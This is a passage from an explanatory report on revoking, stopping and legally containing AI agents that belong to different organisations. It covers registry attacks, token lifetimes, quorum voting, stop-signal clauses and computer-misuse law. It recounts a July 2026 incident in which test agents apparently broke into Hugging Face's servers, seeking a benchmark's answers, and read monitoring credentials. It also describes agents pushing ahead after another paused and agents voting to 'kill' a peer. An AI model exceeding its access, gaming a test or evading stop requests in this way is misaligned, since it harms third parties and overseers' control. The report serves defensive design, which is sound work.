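1. A person proves their identity to the Provider and registers their agents. For each agent, the person submits its network address, its public keys and a batch of one-time keys. Agents can't register other agents.
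2. The person writes a contact policy for each agent. It lists who may contact the agent and how many one-time keys each of them may receive.
3. When agent 7 wants to contact agent 1, it asks the Provider. If agent 1's policy allows this, the Provider sends agent 7 the address and a single one-time key, and reduces agent 7's allowance by one.
4. Agent 7 presents the key to agent 1. Each of them combines one of its own secret keys with a public key of the other, which gives both the same secret number. Agent 1 uses this number to encrypt an access token for agent 7.
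5. Agent 7 attaches the token to every request. Agent 1 checks that it issued the token to agent 7, that the token has not expired, and that agent 7 has not used up the permitted number of requests. The Provider takes no part in this check.

A person can deactivate their own agents at any time, after which other agents can no longer find them. Nobody can deactivate another person's agent, but anyone can block it by setting its allowance to −1 in their own agents' policies. The company can deactivate agents 1 to 5 but can only block agents 6 and 7, which can still contact anyone else who allows it.

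When several rules match, the Provider applies the most specific one, so a new rule blocking all the outside company's agents has no effect on agent 7 if an older rule names it. A contact policy covers only incoming contact, so agent 1 can still start a conversation with agent 7 and believe the reply unless the company prevents that separately. SAGA doesn't control agents' passwords for outside tools, so the company has to revoke those itself.

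The design does limit copies well. If a hijacked agent copies itself to another machine, the copy can't register, so it has to use the original's identity and keys. Blocking the original therefore blocks the copy too.

### How long a revoked agent can still act

Blocking agent 7 stops it from getting new one-time keys, but it can still use the tokens it already holds. Syros and colleagues tried eight attacks on their system, and seven failed. In the eighth, a malicious agent with a valid token succeeded and could keep using the token until it expired or reached its request limit.

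Suppose tokens last 30 minutes and allow 10 requests each. If agent 7 has a token for each of the other six agents and renews them all just before the block, it can send up to 60 requests over almost half an hour. It may get a little more time if it has an unused one-time key, since agent 1 exchanges the key for a token without consulting the Provider. Syros and colleagues used a limit of 10 requests in their timing tests but did not set a standard lifetime.

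Syros and colleagues write in their security analysis that a token also stops working when its holder is deactivated or removed from the victim's contact list. But the check they specify for each request covers only the token's owner, expiry and request limit, so the receiving agent would have to learn about the revocation another way. The Provider could notify every agent that might have issued a token to agent 7, and those agents could delete their stored copies. If a notice got lost, the token's expiry date would still limit the damage.

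Shorter tokens are safer but require more visits to the Provider. For *m* requests with a limit of *Q* requests per token, the added time is

(*R* + *c*) × ⌈*m*/*Q*⌉,

where *R* is the time for a message to reach the Provider and return, *c* is the time for the cryptography, about 7 milliseconds, and the brackets mean rounding up. If *R* is 150 milliseconds, 100 requests take an extra 1.6 seconds with a limit of 10, and 15.7 seconds with a new token for every request. Language-model agents are slow enough that either delay is usually tolerable. In the tests by Syros and colleagues, SAGA added 0.165 seconds to tasks that took from 28 seconds to six minutes.

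For the most dangerous actions, the company shouldn't rely on tokens expiring. In the database vote, the coordinator holds the deletion credentials and can check a current list of suspended agents before it counts the votes. Agent 7's vote then stops counting as soon as the agent is suspended, even if its tokens still let it message the other agents.

### When the registry itself is compromised

SAGA's protections assume that the Provider follows its own rules. Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, two of whom also worked on SAGA, examined what happens when it doesn't. They split the Provider into a controller, which enforces the contact policies, and a database, which they ran as several copies. They kept the copies consistent with Raft, a protocol that tolerates crashed copies but not ones that send false data, so an attacker who controls the leading copy can return false answers. Laws and colleagues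 carried out 16 attacks and sorted them into six classes of harm.

| Harm | Example | What remains after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping users out | The Provider changes a new user's password before storing it | The user may be locked out permanently, because each person can have only one account |
| Admitting users without an identity check | The Provider skips the check | Everyone may have to prove their identity again |
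| Leaking private data | The Provider copies email addresses and passwords | The attacker keeps the data |
| Blocking changes to an agent | The Provider discards a revocation but reports success | The owner can repeat the revocation but can't undo what the agent did in the meantime |
| Allowing forbidden contact | The Provider gives a malicious agent all of its victim's one-time keys | The rules work again, but the victim may already have leaked data or taken a harmful action |
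| Preventing permitted contact | The Provider deletes an agent's one-time keys | Contact resumes, but missed work may have caused lasting errors |

A discarded revocation is especially dangerous because the company believes it has dealt with the problem. It deactivates agent 3 and receives a confirmation, but other agents can still find agent 3 and talk to it. Handing out extra keys defeats the time limit on tokens. If agent 7 has 50 of agent 1's one-time keys, it can obtain 50 more tokens after the company blocks it, without asking the Provider again.

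### Four ways to protect the registry

Full Byzantine replication is the strongest of the four remedies that Laws and colleagues tested. It needs four copies instead of three to tolerate one faulty copy. A single malicious copy can then no longer discard a revocation or invent a permission. But the copies must exchange many more messages, and throughput for the most common kind of request fell to about 1% of the original. The total overhead would be somewhat higher, because these tests replicated only the database, and complete protection requires replicating the controller too.

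That loss matters far more to a platform with thousands of agents than to a group of seven, which needs at most 42 introductions for every agent to contact every other. The delay is also modest, since the registry's part of a task took 2.45 seconds instead of 0.32, while the models themselves took between 8 and 34 seconds. However, the protection depends on keeping the copies separate, because an administrator who can log in to all four can change all four. Replication also doesn't prevent leaks, since any copy that stores the data can leak it.

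Monitoring takes far fewer resources. A separate program compares the requests and answers that pass through the Provider with the changes in the database. It checks that every successful request leads to a matching change within a short time, and that every change came from a request. It also checks each permission against the contact policy in force at that moment. If the company deactivates agent 3 and the database doesn't change, the program raises an alarm.

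Laws and colleagues set the waiting time to 100 milliseconds, long enough to avoid nearly all false alarms when the controller and database are on opposite coasts of the United States. Monitoring detected every attack they introduced and kept about 95% of the throughput. But it requires access to the servers and their traffic, and it fails if the attacker also controls the monitoring program.

Users without that access can audit the Provider from outside. An auditor registers test agents and makes requests with known right answers. For example, it deactivates a test agent and then tries to reach it, or it checks that the Provider refuses contact between two agents whose policies forbid it. Suppose the Provider misbehaves in a share α of cases, each check detects misbehaviour with probability *q*, and the auditor makes *m* checks every δ seconds. The expected time until detection is

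δ / (1 − (1 − α*q*)*ᵐ*).

Four perfect checks every 15 seconds take about 20 seconds on average to catch a Provider that misbehaves 30% of the time, and more than six minutes to catch one that misbehaves 1% of the time. When audits made up a quarter of all traffic, the system kept about 85% of its throughput.

The formula assumes that the attacker treats the auditor like every other user, as the attacks in the experiment did. An attacker who wants to protect one agent has no reason to attack indiscriminately. If the Provider ignores only the revocation of agent 3, it will pass every test that uses other agents. After each real revocation, the company should therefore try to reach the revoked agent, using an account that the agent's policy previously allowed and that the Provider doesn't associate with the investigation.

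The hybrid design divides the registry into parts and gives the most sensitive agents a part with Byzantine replication. With one such part and nine monitored ones, the delay averaged 0.63 seconds across all parts, about twice the original, but the sensitive agents still have to wait for the slower protocol.

| Remedy | Measured cost | Worth its price when |
|---|---|---|
| Byzantine replication | About 1% of the throughput remains | One ignored revocation could do irreversible harm, and there are few requests |
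| Monitoring | About 95% remains | The registry's operator controls the servers and can accept a short delay before detection |
| Auditing | About 85% remains | Users depend on a registry that somebody else runs |
| Hybrid | The average delay doubles | A few agents among many have dangerous powers |

For the database vote, the company could monitor its own registry, and the outside company could audit it. Full replication would add little, because the coordinator already controls the deletion and keeps its own list of suspended agents. Replication would be worthwhile if the registry were the only thing preventing a revoked agent from deleting data.

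When a check reveals a compromised Provider, Laws and colleagues recommend reinstalling the affected part from a trusted copy while users pause their agents. The company should then compare its own record of revocations with the repaired database and repeat any that are missing. It should also replace any one-time keys the attacker could have copied.

### Voting with six agents

Expelling one agent from a group of seven lowers the number of Byzantine members the group can tolerate from two to one, and the smallest safe quorum from five to four. Any two quorums of four then share at least 4 + 4 − 6 = 2 agents, at least one of which is compliant.

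Suppose agents 6 and 7 are malicious. If the company expels agent 7, one malicious agent remains among six, which is the most that six agents can tolerate. But if it expels agent 4, a sound agent that rejected the deletion because of the annual audit, both malicious agents remain. They can then support opposite decisions in two groups of four that share no compliant agent. Even if a coordinator prevents such double voting, the malicious agents need only two mistaken agents to vote with them to get a bad deletion approved, instead of the three they needed before the expulsion.

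The company often won't know at first whether it has expelled the right agent. It can protect itself by keeping the quorum at five.

| Expelled agent | Quorum of four | Quorum of five |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 7, malicious | Safe, and the group can decide even if agent 6 and one slow agent don't vote | Safe, but all five compliant agents must agree if agent 6 doesn't vote |
| Agent 4, sound | Unsafe, because agents 6 and 7 exceed the limit | No conflicting decisions, but agents 6 and 7 can block every decision |

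If the quorum stays at five, a wrongful expulsion can stall the deletion but can't make it easier to approve. The company can lower the quorum to four once the investigation confirms that the expelled agent was malicious. If the company instead adds a suitable replacement, the group again has seven members and a quorum of five, and can tolerate two faulty agents.

All the agents must also switch to the new membership at the same point. Otherwise some may count four votes out of six as enough while others still wait for five out of seven. The company can record the expulsion as a numbered entry in the shared list and apply the new rules to every request after it. Votes already under way should start again.

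### Who decides, and how an operator can appeal

No vote is needed to cut off an agent whose key has signed two contradictory messages, but most cases depend on weaker evidence, which other agents judge poorly. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) reports that in one of Emergence AI's simulations, agents accepted false information from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" one of the group.

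Malicious agents can also exploit such votes, and each expulsion can make the next one easier. Suppose agents 6 and 7 in a group of seven are malicious, and expelling a member takes a simple majority of the other agents. To expel agent 4, they need four of six votes, so they have to persuade two other agents. They then need three of five votes to expel agent 5, so they have to persuade only one.

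*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a division of powers for agents with different owners. The agents write the working rules for their tasks, but they can't change the rules by which others judge them. Ordinary software freezes a suspected agent's work automatically, without waiting for a person to respond. People set the thresholds for a freeze and make the final judgement, and every agent has a responsible person on record who bears the penalties.

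The company can use a simpler version. A program suspends an agent that meets a published condition, such as a confirmed contradiction or two independent alarms, and a person decides whether to expel it. The other agents can submit evidence but have no vote. The person needs a deadline, because if nobody reviews the suspension, the agent is in effect expelled without anyone having decided to expel it.

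The agent's operator should be able to appeal, since it may know about a stolen key, a broken data source or a harmless software update that the company can't see. The procedure could run as follows:

1. The company tells the operator at once which agent it has suspended, under which rule, and on what evidence. It includes the signed messages and log entries, but it can withhold the detector's details if an attacker could use them to avoid detection.
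2. The operator responds with the agent's saved inputs, memory and instructions, or with evidence that somebody else used its key.
3. Someone who didn't order the suspension reviews both sides' evidence and repeats the decisive tests. If the agent belongs to another company, both companies should have accepted this reviewer in advance.
4. The reviewer confirms the expulsion, lifts the suspension, or readmits the agent on trial with new keys.

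During the appeal, the agent stays suspended and the group should postpone irreversible decisions. If the appeal succeeds, the company should also review every decision that the agent's vote would have changed.

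## Stopping someone else's agent by prior agreement

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws, and the agents were apparently looking for its answers. Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its servers, but only OpenAI could switch them off. For nine days after the break-in began, neither company knew the agents were OpenAI's.

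### Nine days in July

The table combines Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), written before the company knew whose agents were involved, with the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alarm. Staff trace it to the test and advise that the test can continue. | |
| July 5–7 | After the agents cause an outage, staff revoke their credentials. The tests resume on July 7. | |
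| July 11–13 | Nobody notices the break-in. | Agents run code on 41 production servers. |
| By July 16 | | Software flags the intrusion. Staff close the entry points, replace credentials, inform law enforcement and publish a notice. |
| July 17 | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected. | |
| July 19 | An alarm about OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation. | |
| July 20 | Staff find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, contact Hugging Face and block the test. | Hugging Face confirms that it has already replaced two of these credentials. |
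| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role. | |

Hugging Face's defences protected Hugging Face but did not stop the agents, and its public notice did not lead OpenAI to them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents began turning back to OpenAI's internal networks on July 13, which eventually set off the alarm. By then they had administrator access to a group of OpenAI's research servers.

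OpenAI needed only about a day after the alarm to make the connection, but stopping everything took longer. It believed it had shut down all work with that family of models by July 23, but then found another version in use on July 29. An operator that doesn't know how many copies of an agent are running can't reliably promise to stop the agent.

A direct line between the two companies might have saved a few days, but the alarm on June 27, two weeks before the break-in, was a bigger missed chance. There may have been an even earlier chance. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* describes evidence from an independent researcher that the agents were testing Hugging Face's servers on May 13. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have said their models, too, hacked real systems during testing.

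### One's own side and the other party's system

Hugging Face did not need anyone's permission to close its entry points and replace its credentials. In the database vote, the company can also act without permission to refuse messages from agents 6 and 7, limit their requests, revoke credentials it issued to them, and exclude their votes from the count. These steps change nothing on the outside company's computers, whereas halting agent 6, editing its instructions or deleting its memory would change what is running or stored there.

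The deciding factor is whose system a step changes, not how badly it affects the agent. Revoking a password that the company issued may leave agent 6 unable to do any work, but it changes only the company's own system. Sending a message to trick agent 6 into erasing its memory is an attempt to change the outside company's system, even though the message travels through an ordinary channel.

Hugging Face came close to this line. Its summary, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), describes retrieving some of the agents' logs during a "counter-intervention". The logs helped Hugging Face reconstruct about 17,600 actions, but they were on an outside machine that the agents had used as a base and that neither company owned. Copying logs from such a machine without its owner's consent is reaching in, however useful the logs are, and may break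 computer-misuse law.

The company can protect itself without outside help if the harm has to pass through its own systems. Agent 7, for example, can't get the database deleted once the coordinator ignores its vote. But the outside company manages the storage, so agent 6 may be able to delete backups kept on the outside company's computers. The company can't block that from its own side, so it needs the outside company to stop agent 6 and should arrange this before anything goes wrong.

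### Five ways to agree beforehand

The parties can consent in a contract, accept a platform's rules, join a shared registry, agree to obey a stop signal, or at least exchange the names of people to call. The table suggests terms for each.

| Arrangement | Who decides | On what evidence | For how long | Who pays for a wrongful stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Either party at first, then a reviewer both have accepted | Grounds listed in the contract | Hours, or days if the reviewer agrees | The party that asked for the stop, if it had no listed ground |
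| Platform rules | The platform | Its own measurements and the members' signed records | Until the operator fixes the fault or wins an appeal | The platform, up to a limit in its terms |
| Shared registry | Several members with different owners | Signed proof that any member can check | Until a fixed review date | A fund that all members pay into |
| Stop signal | The sender, within limits the operator has accepted | A signed statement of the ground | Minutes or hours, after which it lapses | The sender, if the ground was false |
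| Incident contact | The agent's operator | Whatever the caller can show | As long as the operator chooses | The operator, since it made the decision |

A contract has to define its terms, including "stop". In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that agents from different organisations may use the same term, such as "authorised" or "deadline", with different meanings. "Stop" is just as ambiguous, since it could mean that the agent finishes its current action, drops it halfway, or loses its memory.

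The payment terms influence how readily a party asks for a stop. Suppose a suspected agent is hijacked with probability *p*, a stop would then prevent a loss *L*, and a needless stop costs *C*. Stopping the agent is worthwhile if

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

With the 15% from the earlier detector example, *L* has to be at least 5.7 times *C*. Losing the only backup easily meets that test. If the company had to pay for every needless stop, it would make this comparison itself but give too little weight to losses that fall on others, such as the storage company's other customers. If it never had to pay, it would stop agents on weak suspicions. A list of accepted grounds is a reasonable compromise, because the two sides don't have to argue about *p* afterwards.

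Platform rules work well where one party already runs the place where the agents meet. In a marketplace example by Reid and colleagues, sellers' pricing agents settle on high prices without communicating. The marketplace, which can see everyone's prices, suspends the agents automatically. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping the trigger levels for some automatic limits secret so that agents can't stay just below them. This secrecy makes a suspension harder to contest. A platform could publish the rule, keep the exact number secret, and show the number to whoever hears the appeal.

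A shared registry can cut an agent off from many organisations at once, but it needs the power to deactivate another person's agent. SAGA lacks this power, and members would have to grant it when they join. When they act on complaints, members should count owners rather than agents, because one owner can register many agents. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents, to about 17,000 people.

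A revocation also has to reach the agent in time. Reid and colleagues describe a purchasing agent with permission to spend $20,000. Its owner lowers the limit to $10,000 during a negotiation that lasts several days, but the agent, which checked its limit only at the start, closes the deal for more than $10,000. The program that carries out an agent's actions should therefore check the registry immediately before each important action.

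A stop signal should go to that program rather than to the language model, because ordinary code can check the sender's signature and refuse further tool calls. In the July incident, agents received such requests as text, with mixed results. OpenAI found that when one agent asked the others to hold while it prepared its next step, they waited. Another agent complained that others had ignored requests to pause. A third agent stopped before running unauthorised code, and another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

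A dishonest operator can confirm a stop and leave the agent running, so the company still needs its own blocks.

The incident contact is the easiest arrangement to set up and would probably have helped most in July. The contact must answer at any hour. The break-in at Hugging Face spread over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day. But a contact helps only if the caller knows whose agent it is. Hugging Face eventually found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence.

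The contacts should also agree in advance what help each side will give. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked its requests because the requests contained real attack code, so it had to use an open model on its own machines. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives defenders wider access (OpenAI, 2026). Afterwards, Hugging Face's chief executive publicly asked OpenAI for the agents' records and $100 million. eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* reported at the time that OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either.

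### How stock exchanges stop a trading program

Stock exchanges have dealt with other people's faulty programs for years. When a trading firm joins an exchange, it accepts rules that let the exchange refuse orders from the firm's software, cancel those still waiting, and sometimes undo completed trades.

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, is the standard example of why this matters. On August 1, 2012, it put new software on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth. According to an October 2013 order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the firm's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million. The system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before trading began, but nobody acted on them. After the trouble started, staff made it worse by removing the new software from the seven servers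 where it worked. An operator may not know how to stop its own program in an emergency, which is a good argument for a second switch outside the firm.

The European Union requires trading venues to have such a switch. Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/584 lets a venue cancel a member's waiting orders in three situations: the member asks because it can't cancel them itself, the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or the venue or a regulator has suspended the member. The venue does this by deleting entries from its own order book, without touching the member's computers. On Nasdaq's options markets, a member can also trigger the switch by sending one message. The member then can't send new orders until it has spoken to the exchange's staff, so a faulty program can't resume trading on its own.

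Undoing completed trades is harder, because somebody else has relied on them. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission found in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* that more than 20,000 trades during that day's "flash crash" took place at prices over 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. The exchanges cancelled these trades, but chose the 60% threshold only after the crash. If a trader had bought a share at $5 and resold it at $38, the exchanges might cancel the purchase but let the sale stand. The trader then had to buy another share to deliver, and lost $2 if the price had recovered to $40.

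The exchanges then set the thresholds in advance. For an error in a few stocks, a trade had to be at least 10% away from the reference price to be cancelled if the share cost up to $25, 5% if it cost up to $50, and 3% if it cost more. For an error in 20 or more stocks, the threshold was 30%. A firm normally had 30 minutes to ask for a review, and it could appeal to a panel that included other members. Under the 30% rule, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six of the 154 stocks that Knight's error had affected, and Knight bore nearly all of its own loss. Automatic price bands have since replaced much of this process by preventing extreme trades.

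Agent operators can copy much of this, especially the thresholds fixed beforehand, the short deadlines, and the rule that a person must approve the restart. Cancelling trades is a poorer guide, because a trade is an entry in a record that the exchange can reverse, while nobody can reverse the deletion of a database with no backup. Also, no market price shows how far an agent's judgement is from the right one.

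### Agents that have agreed to nothing

All these arrangements require the parties to have joined some shared scheme. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents under one organisation, agents from several organisations under shared rules, and agents that meet in the open with no common rules. The database vote belongs to the second group. For the third, Reid and colleagues conclude that no central party has the standing to issue identities or enforce a shutdown for all the agents.

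Revocation also fails there for a practical reason. Without a central provider in contact with everyone who might check a credential, nobody can reliably announce that it is no longer valid. Current systems work around this with credentials that expire quickly, which suits a short visit to a website better than an agent that runs for months. The web solved a similar problem with Let's Encrypt, a free service that automatically issues the certificates websites use to prove their identity. Agents have no equivalent, and Reid and colleagues see no single party with the authority or the money to build one.

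They also find that no single operator can halt a failure that spreads through shared registries, identity services and marketplaces. Exchanges can pause trading and software registries can withdraw a bad release, but only on their own platforms. Operators have no forum to coordinate a wider halt, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered one.

The Australian report analyses existing research and practice rather than running an experiment, but the July incident fits its analysis well. OpenAI found that its models had used four accounts on four outside services during the attack, including one to relay traffic and another to store data. Each service could close the account on its own system, but none could see the whole attack or stop the agents behind it.

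An organisation whose agents work in open settings can at least limit what its own agents can do. Reid and colleagues suggest capping an agent's spending and number of actions, and setting a policy on which strangers it may deal with and for what stakes.

### When the power to stop is the danger

Anyone who can stop an agent can also do so when stopping it causes harm. The outside company could threaten to halt its agents' work during a dispute over fees. A thief who stole the company's stop key could stop the agents that lock out intruders just before breaking in. The agents might also obtain the key. In July, OpenAI's agents were able to read 956 secrets stored on its internal systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, according to Axios.

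A US federal appeals court has taken this kind of worry seriously. The AI company Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On September 25, 2026, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The appeals ruling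 still stood in mid-November.

One way to limit abuse is to allow the other side only to pause the agent, which is much less dangerous than letting it rewrite the agent's instructions. Pauses should expire automatically, and both sides should keep a signed log of them all, so that neither can hide an abuse or invent one.

Another option is to divide the power to stop the agent among several parties. Suppose the company, the outside operator and an independent reviewer each hold a key. In a given emergency, each key has a 1% chance of being in the wrong hands, each holder has a 5% chance of being unreachable, and all these events are independent.

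| Keys needed for a stop | Chance that stolen keys are enough | Chance that too few holders are reachable |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 3.0% | 0.01% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 14.3% |

Requiring two of the three keys is a good compromise for a long stop. For a short one, a single key may be better, because a few minutes' delay can do more harm than a brief false alarm. The figures are invented, and they are too optimistic if all three keys are on one compromised network. The holders should keep the keys on separate machines that no agent can reach.

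Even with these safeguards, some customers, such as an army, may reject any pause that an outsider can trigger, however short. A supplier can also influence a model through updates, without sending a stop signal. Such a customer can hold the only switch and run the model where the supplier has no access, but then it can't count on the supplier to stop the model if its own staff fail to. For an ordinary business, the July incident suggests that having nobody ready to stop an agent is the greater danger.

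### A clause for agents 6 and 7

In the clause below, the Company owns the database and the Operator runs agents 6 and 7. The time limits are starting points for negotiation. The Operator's pause can safely lapse after a few hours because the Company's own blocks stay in place.

1. This clause covers agents 6 and 7 and every copy of them. The Operator keeps an up-to-date list of the copies and of the credentials each one holds.
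2. The Company may at any time refuse these agents' messages, limit their requests, withdraw credentials it has issued, or set their votes aside. It tells the Operator why within one hour. The quorum stays at five. Nobody deletes the database until the reviewer has looked at the evidence, including any objection the agent raised. The reviewer has five working days.
3. The Company may send the Operator a stop signal if it has one of three grounds: two contradictory votes signed with the agent's key, a record of the agent attempting something it had no permission to do, or two alarms based on different evidence. The signal names the agent and the ground and carries the Company's signature.
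4. Within five minutes, the Operator's software blocks all new actions by the agent and its copies and sends a signed confirmation. An action already under way finishes or rolls back, whichever does less harm. If a full stop would interrupt other customers' service, the Operator may instead cut the agent off from the Company's data and backups.
5. The stop ends after four hours. Any two of the Company, the Operator and the reviewer may end it sooner or extend it to a total of three days. The Company may repeat the signal only if it has new evidence.
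6. The signal can only pause an agent. The Company may not enter the Operator's systems, change or delete its agents, or send them messages meant to make them damage themselves.
7. The Operator preserves the agent's inputs, memory, instructions and logs, and gives the reviewer a copy within 24 hours. Both sides log every signal and reply.
8. If the Company had a listed ground, each side bears its own costs, even if the agent turns out to be sound. If it had none, it pays the Operator's direct losses, up to an agreed limit. If the Operator fails to stop the agent in time, it pays for the damage the agent does from then on, up to the same limit.
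9. Each side names a person and a deputy who answer at any hour and have the authority to act. Once a month, without warning, the Company sends a stop signal for a test agent, and the two sides record how long the stop took.

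## Acting on another party's system without its consent

Suppose the two companies never signed such a clause. Agent 6 starts deleting the company's backups on the outside company's servers, and nobody there answers the phone. An engineer at the company finds an old password that still works on the server. Using it to stop the agent would probably be a crime under American or British law, even if the engineer is right about the agent and saves the backups.

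### What the laws prohibit

The main American law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (*18 U.S.C. § 1030*). Britain has the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*. Countries that join the Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), known as the Budapest Convention, must make similar conduct a crime under their own laws.

| Element | United States | United Kingdom | Budapest Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
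| Access | Getting into a computer and obtaining information | Making a computer perform any function in order to reach a program or data | Access to any part of a computer system |
| Authorisation | "Without authorization", which the Act doesn't define | No consent from a person entitled to give it | "Without right", which national law has to fill in |
| Knowledge | Intentional access, or a command sent knowingly to cause damage | Knowing that the access or act is unauthorised | Intention |
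| Damage | Any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system | Intended or reckless impairment, even if temporary | Damaging, deleting or altering data, or seriously hindering a system |

Berris (2020), in *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and the 116th Congress*, counts seven categories of conduct that the American Act prohibits. Two of them matter most to a defender. Someone who intentionally enters a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it faces up to a year in prison, or five years if the information is worth more than $5,000. Intentionally causing damage by sending a command is a separate offence, even if the sender never logs in. The maximum is ten years if the victims lose at least $5,000 within a year, and usually one year if they lose less. An engineer who logs in without authorisation only to look and accidentally crashes the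 server can also be guilty.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court compared authorisation to a gate that is either up or down. It depends on whether a person may enter that part of the computer, not on why they do so. If the outside company's customer website has a button for suspending agent 6 and the company's account is allowed to use it, the company can press it. But a password that the outside company forgot to cancel does not give the company permission.

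The British Act is stricter about access. An engineer commits an offence by trying to reach a program or data while knowing that nobody has consented, even if the engineer obtains nothing. The maximum sentence is two years, or ten for impairing a program. Both maximums rise steeply if the act risks serious damage, for example to energy supplies or health services. The Act leaves police search powers and other statutory powers intact but contains no defence for a private defender.

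English courts have applied the Computer Misuse Act 1990 to people who meant well. Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant, donated to a disaster appeal, began to suspect that the website was fake, and tested it by altering the web address. A London court convicted him in 2005, though the judge expressed regret. Guinchard (2022) argues for a public interest defence that would protect security researchers in such cases.

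The Budapest Convention lets countries limit the access offence to cases where somebody gets past security measures, and the data offence to cases of serious harm. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), which is not a binding interpretation, the phrase "without right" also leaves room for defences such as consent, self-defence and necessity. Whether a defender can use them depends on national law.

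### Disabling a stranger's hijacked agent

If the engineer logs in and copies agent 6's memory, that is unauthorised access. Pausing the agent impairs the availability of a program, which is damage under the American definition. The British Act also covers the pause, since temporary impairment counts.

It makes little difference that somebody else hijacked the agent first. The outside company may be just as much a victim, and it still decides who may use the server it owns or rents. The hijacker has no right to control agent 6 and so can't give that right to the engineer. The server may also belong to a cloud provider and hold other customers' data, so a mistake could harm people outside the dispute.

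The agent itself can't give permission either. If agent 6 grants the engineer's request for administrator access, the engineer still needs consent from a person entitled to give it under the British Act. An operator can let its software grant access under set rules, but someone who tricks a language model into breaking those rules doesn't have the operator's consent.

The same problem arises with a message designed to make agent 6 stop. An agent that accepts messages has in some sense consented to them, but that consent has limits. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager had sent his former employer about five million emails, and the High Court in London held that the owner of an email system consents to ordinary messages but not to messages sent to disrupt the system. "Please stop, you are deleting our backups" is probably an ordinary message, while a false system notice telling the agent to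 erase its memory is much closer to the teenager's emails.

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) presents Mantis, a defence that sets up decoy services on the defender's own machines and hides instructions in their replies to attacking agents. One version sends the attacking agent through an endless maze of fake folders, which wastes its time and its operator's money. The other tricks the agent into opening a connection that gives the defender control of the attacker's machine. The maze is much easier to defend legally, because the agent is moving through the defender's own system and can leave. Taking control of the attacker's machine is an intrusion, even though the attacker acted first.

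The engineer's employer also risks a civil suit. The American Act lets a victim sue for compensation if its losses reach $5,000 within a year. The victim can count the costs of investigation, repair and interrupted service. If four engineers each spend 16 hours on the repair at $100 an hour, that alone comes to $6,400.

### What the 2015 information-sharing law permits

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives American companies an explicit but limited right to defend themselves. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, a private organisation may operate a "defensive measure" on its own systems to protect its own rights or property. It may also operate one on another organisation's systems, with that organisation's written consent, to protect the consenting organisation's rights or property.

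This wording doesn't quite fit the database vote, because pausing agent 6 mainly protects the company's database rather than the outside company's property. If the outside company agrees in writing that the company may pause agent 6, that consent should still make the pause authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but the contract should also state that the pause protects both sides.

The 2015 Act's definition of a defensive measure excludes anything that destroys, disables or substantially harms someone else's system without their consent. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (2015) wrote in its report on an early version of the bill, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, that it did not mean to authorise "offensive" steps such as running code on another organisation's systems. The committee accepted minor side effects, so the company's block on agent 6 is still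 a defensive measure even if the agent's unsent messages pile up on the outside company's server. Congress later also excluded measures that provide unauthorised access, which rules out the engineer's login even if it does no harm.

The committee also noted that the bill's protection from lawsuits covered monitoring and information sharing, but not defensive measures. A company that blocks the wrong agent therefore can't rely on that protection.

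The Act is temporary, and its latest extension runs to December 11, 2026. It lapsed during the fall 2025 government shutdown and again in early 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035, but that the Senate had not begun debating its own version by early November. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the Act, insists that a long renewal include a provision on free speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

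Another lapse would affect sharing warnings more than blocking agents. The company can refuse messages on its own server without a special law, but its lawyers may hesitate to send competitors evidence about agent 6.

### The argument over hacking back

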